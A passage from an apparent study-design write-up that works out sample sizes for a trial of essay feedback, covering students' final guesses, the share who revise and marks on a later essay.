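or 596 in all. If 16% don't give a final guess, as in one of Batista and Griffiths' groups, the researchers should recruit 178 per group, or 712. The spread of 2 points is only an assumption, and a pilot with a few dozen students would give a better figure. If the spread were 2.5, each group would need 233 people before allowing for dropouts.

Revision needs a different formula because each student either revises or doesn't. If half of one group revises and the researchers want to detect a rise to 65%, the calculation is

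10.5 × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.65 × 0.35) ÷ 0.15² ≈ 223 people per group

That makes 892 people in all. The study doesn't need extra people to cover dropouts, because anyone who drops out counts as not having revised. A rise from 50% to 60% would be much harder to detect and would take more than 500 people per group.

A trial with about 900 students would therefore be large enough for both outcomes, but it might not be for the new essay two weeks later. If 16% of students didn't write that essay, the trial could reliably detect only differences of at least about a third of a standard deviation, roughly the size of the loss from layered feedback in Cao and colleagues' trial. If marks had a standard deviation of 2 points, that would be about 0.7 points out of 10, and the trial could easily miss any smaller effect on what students learned.
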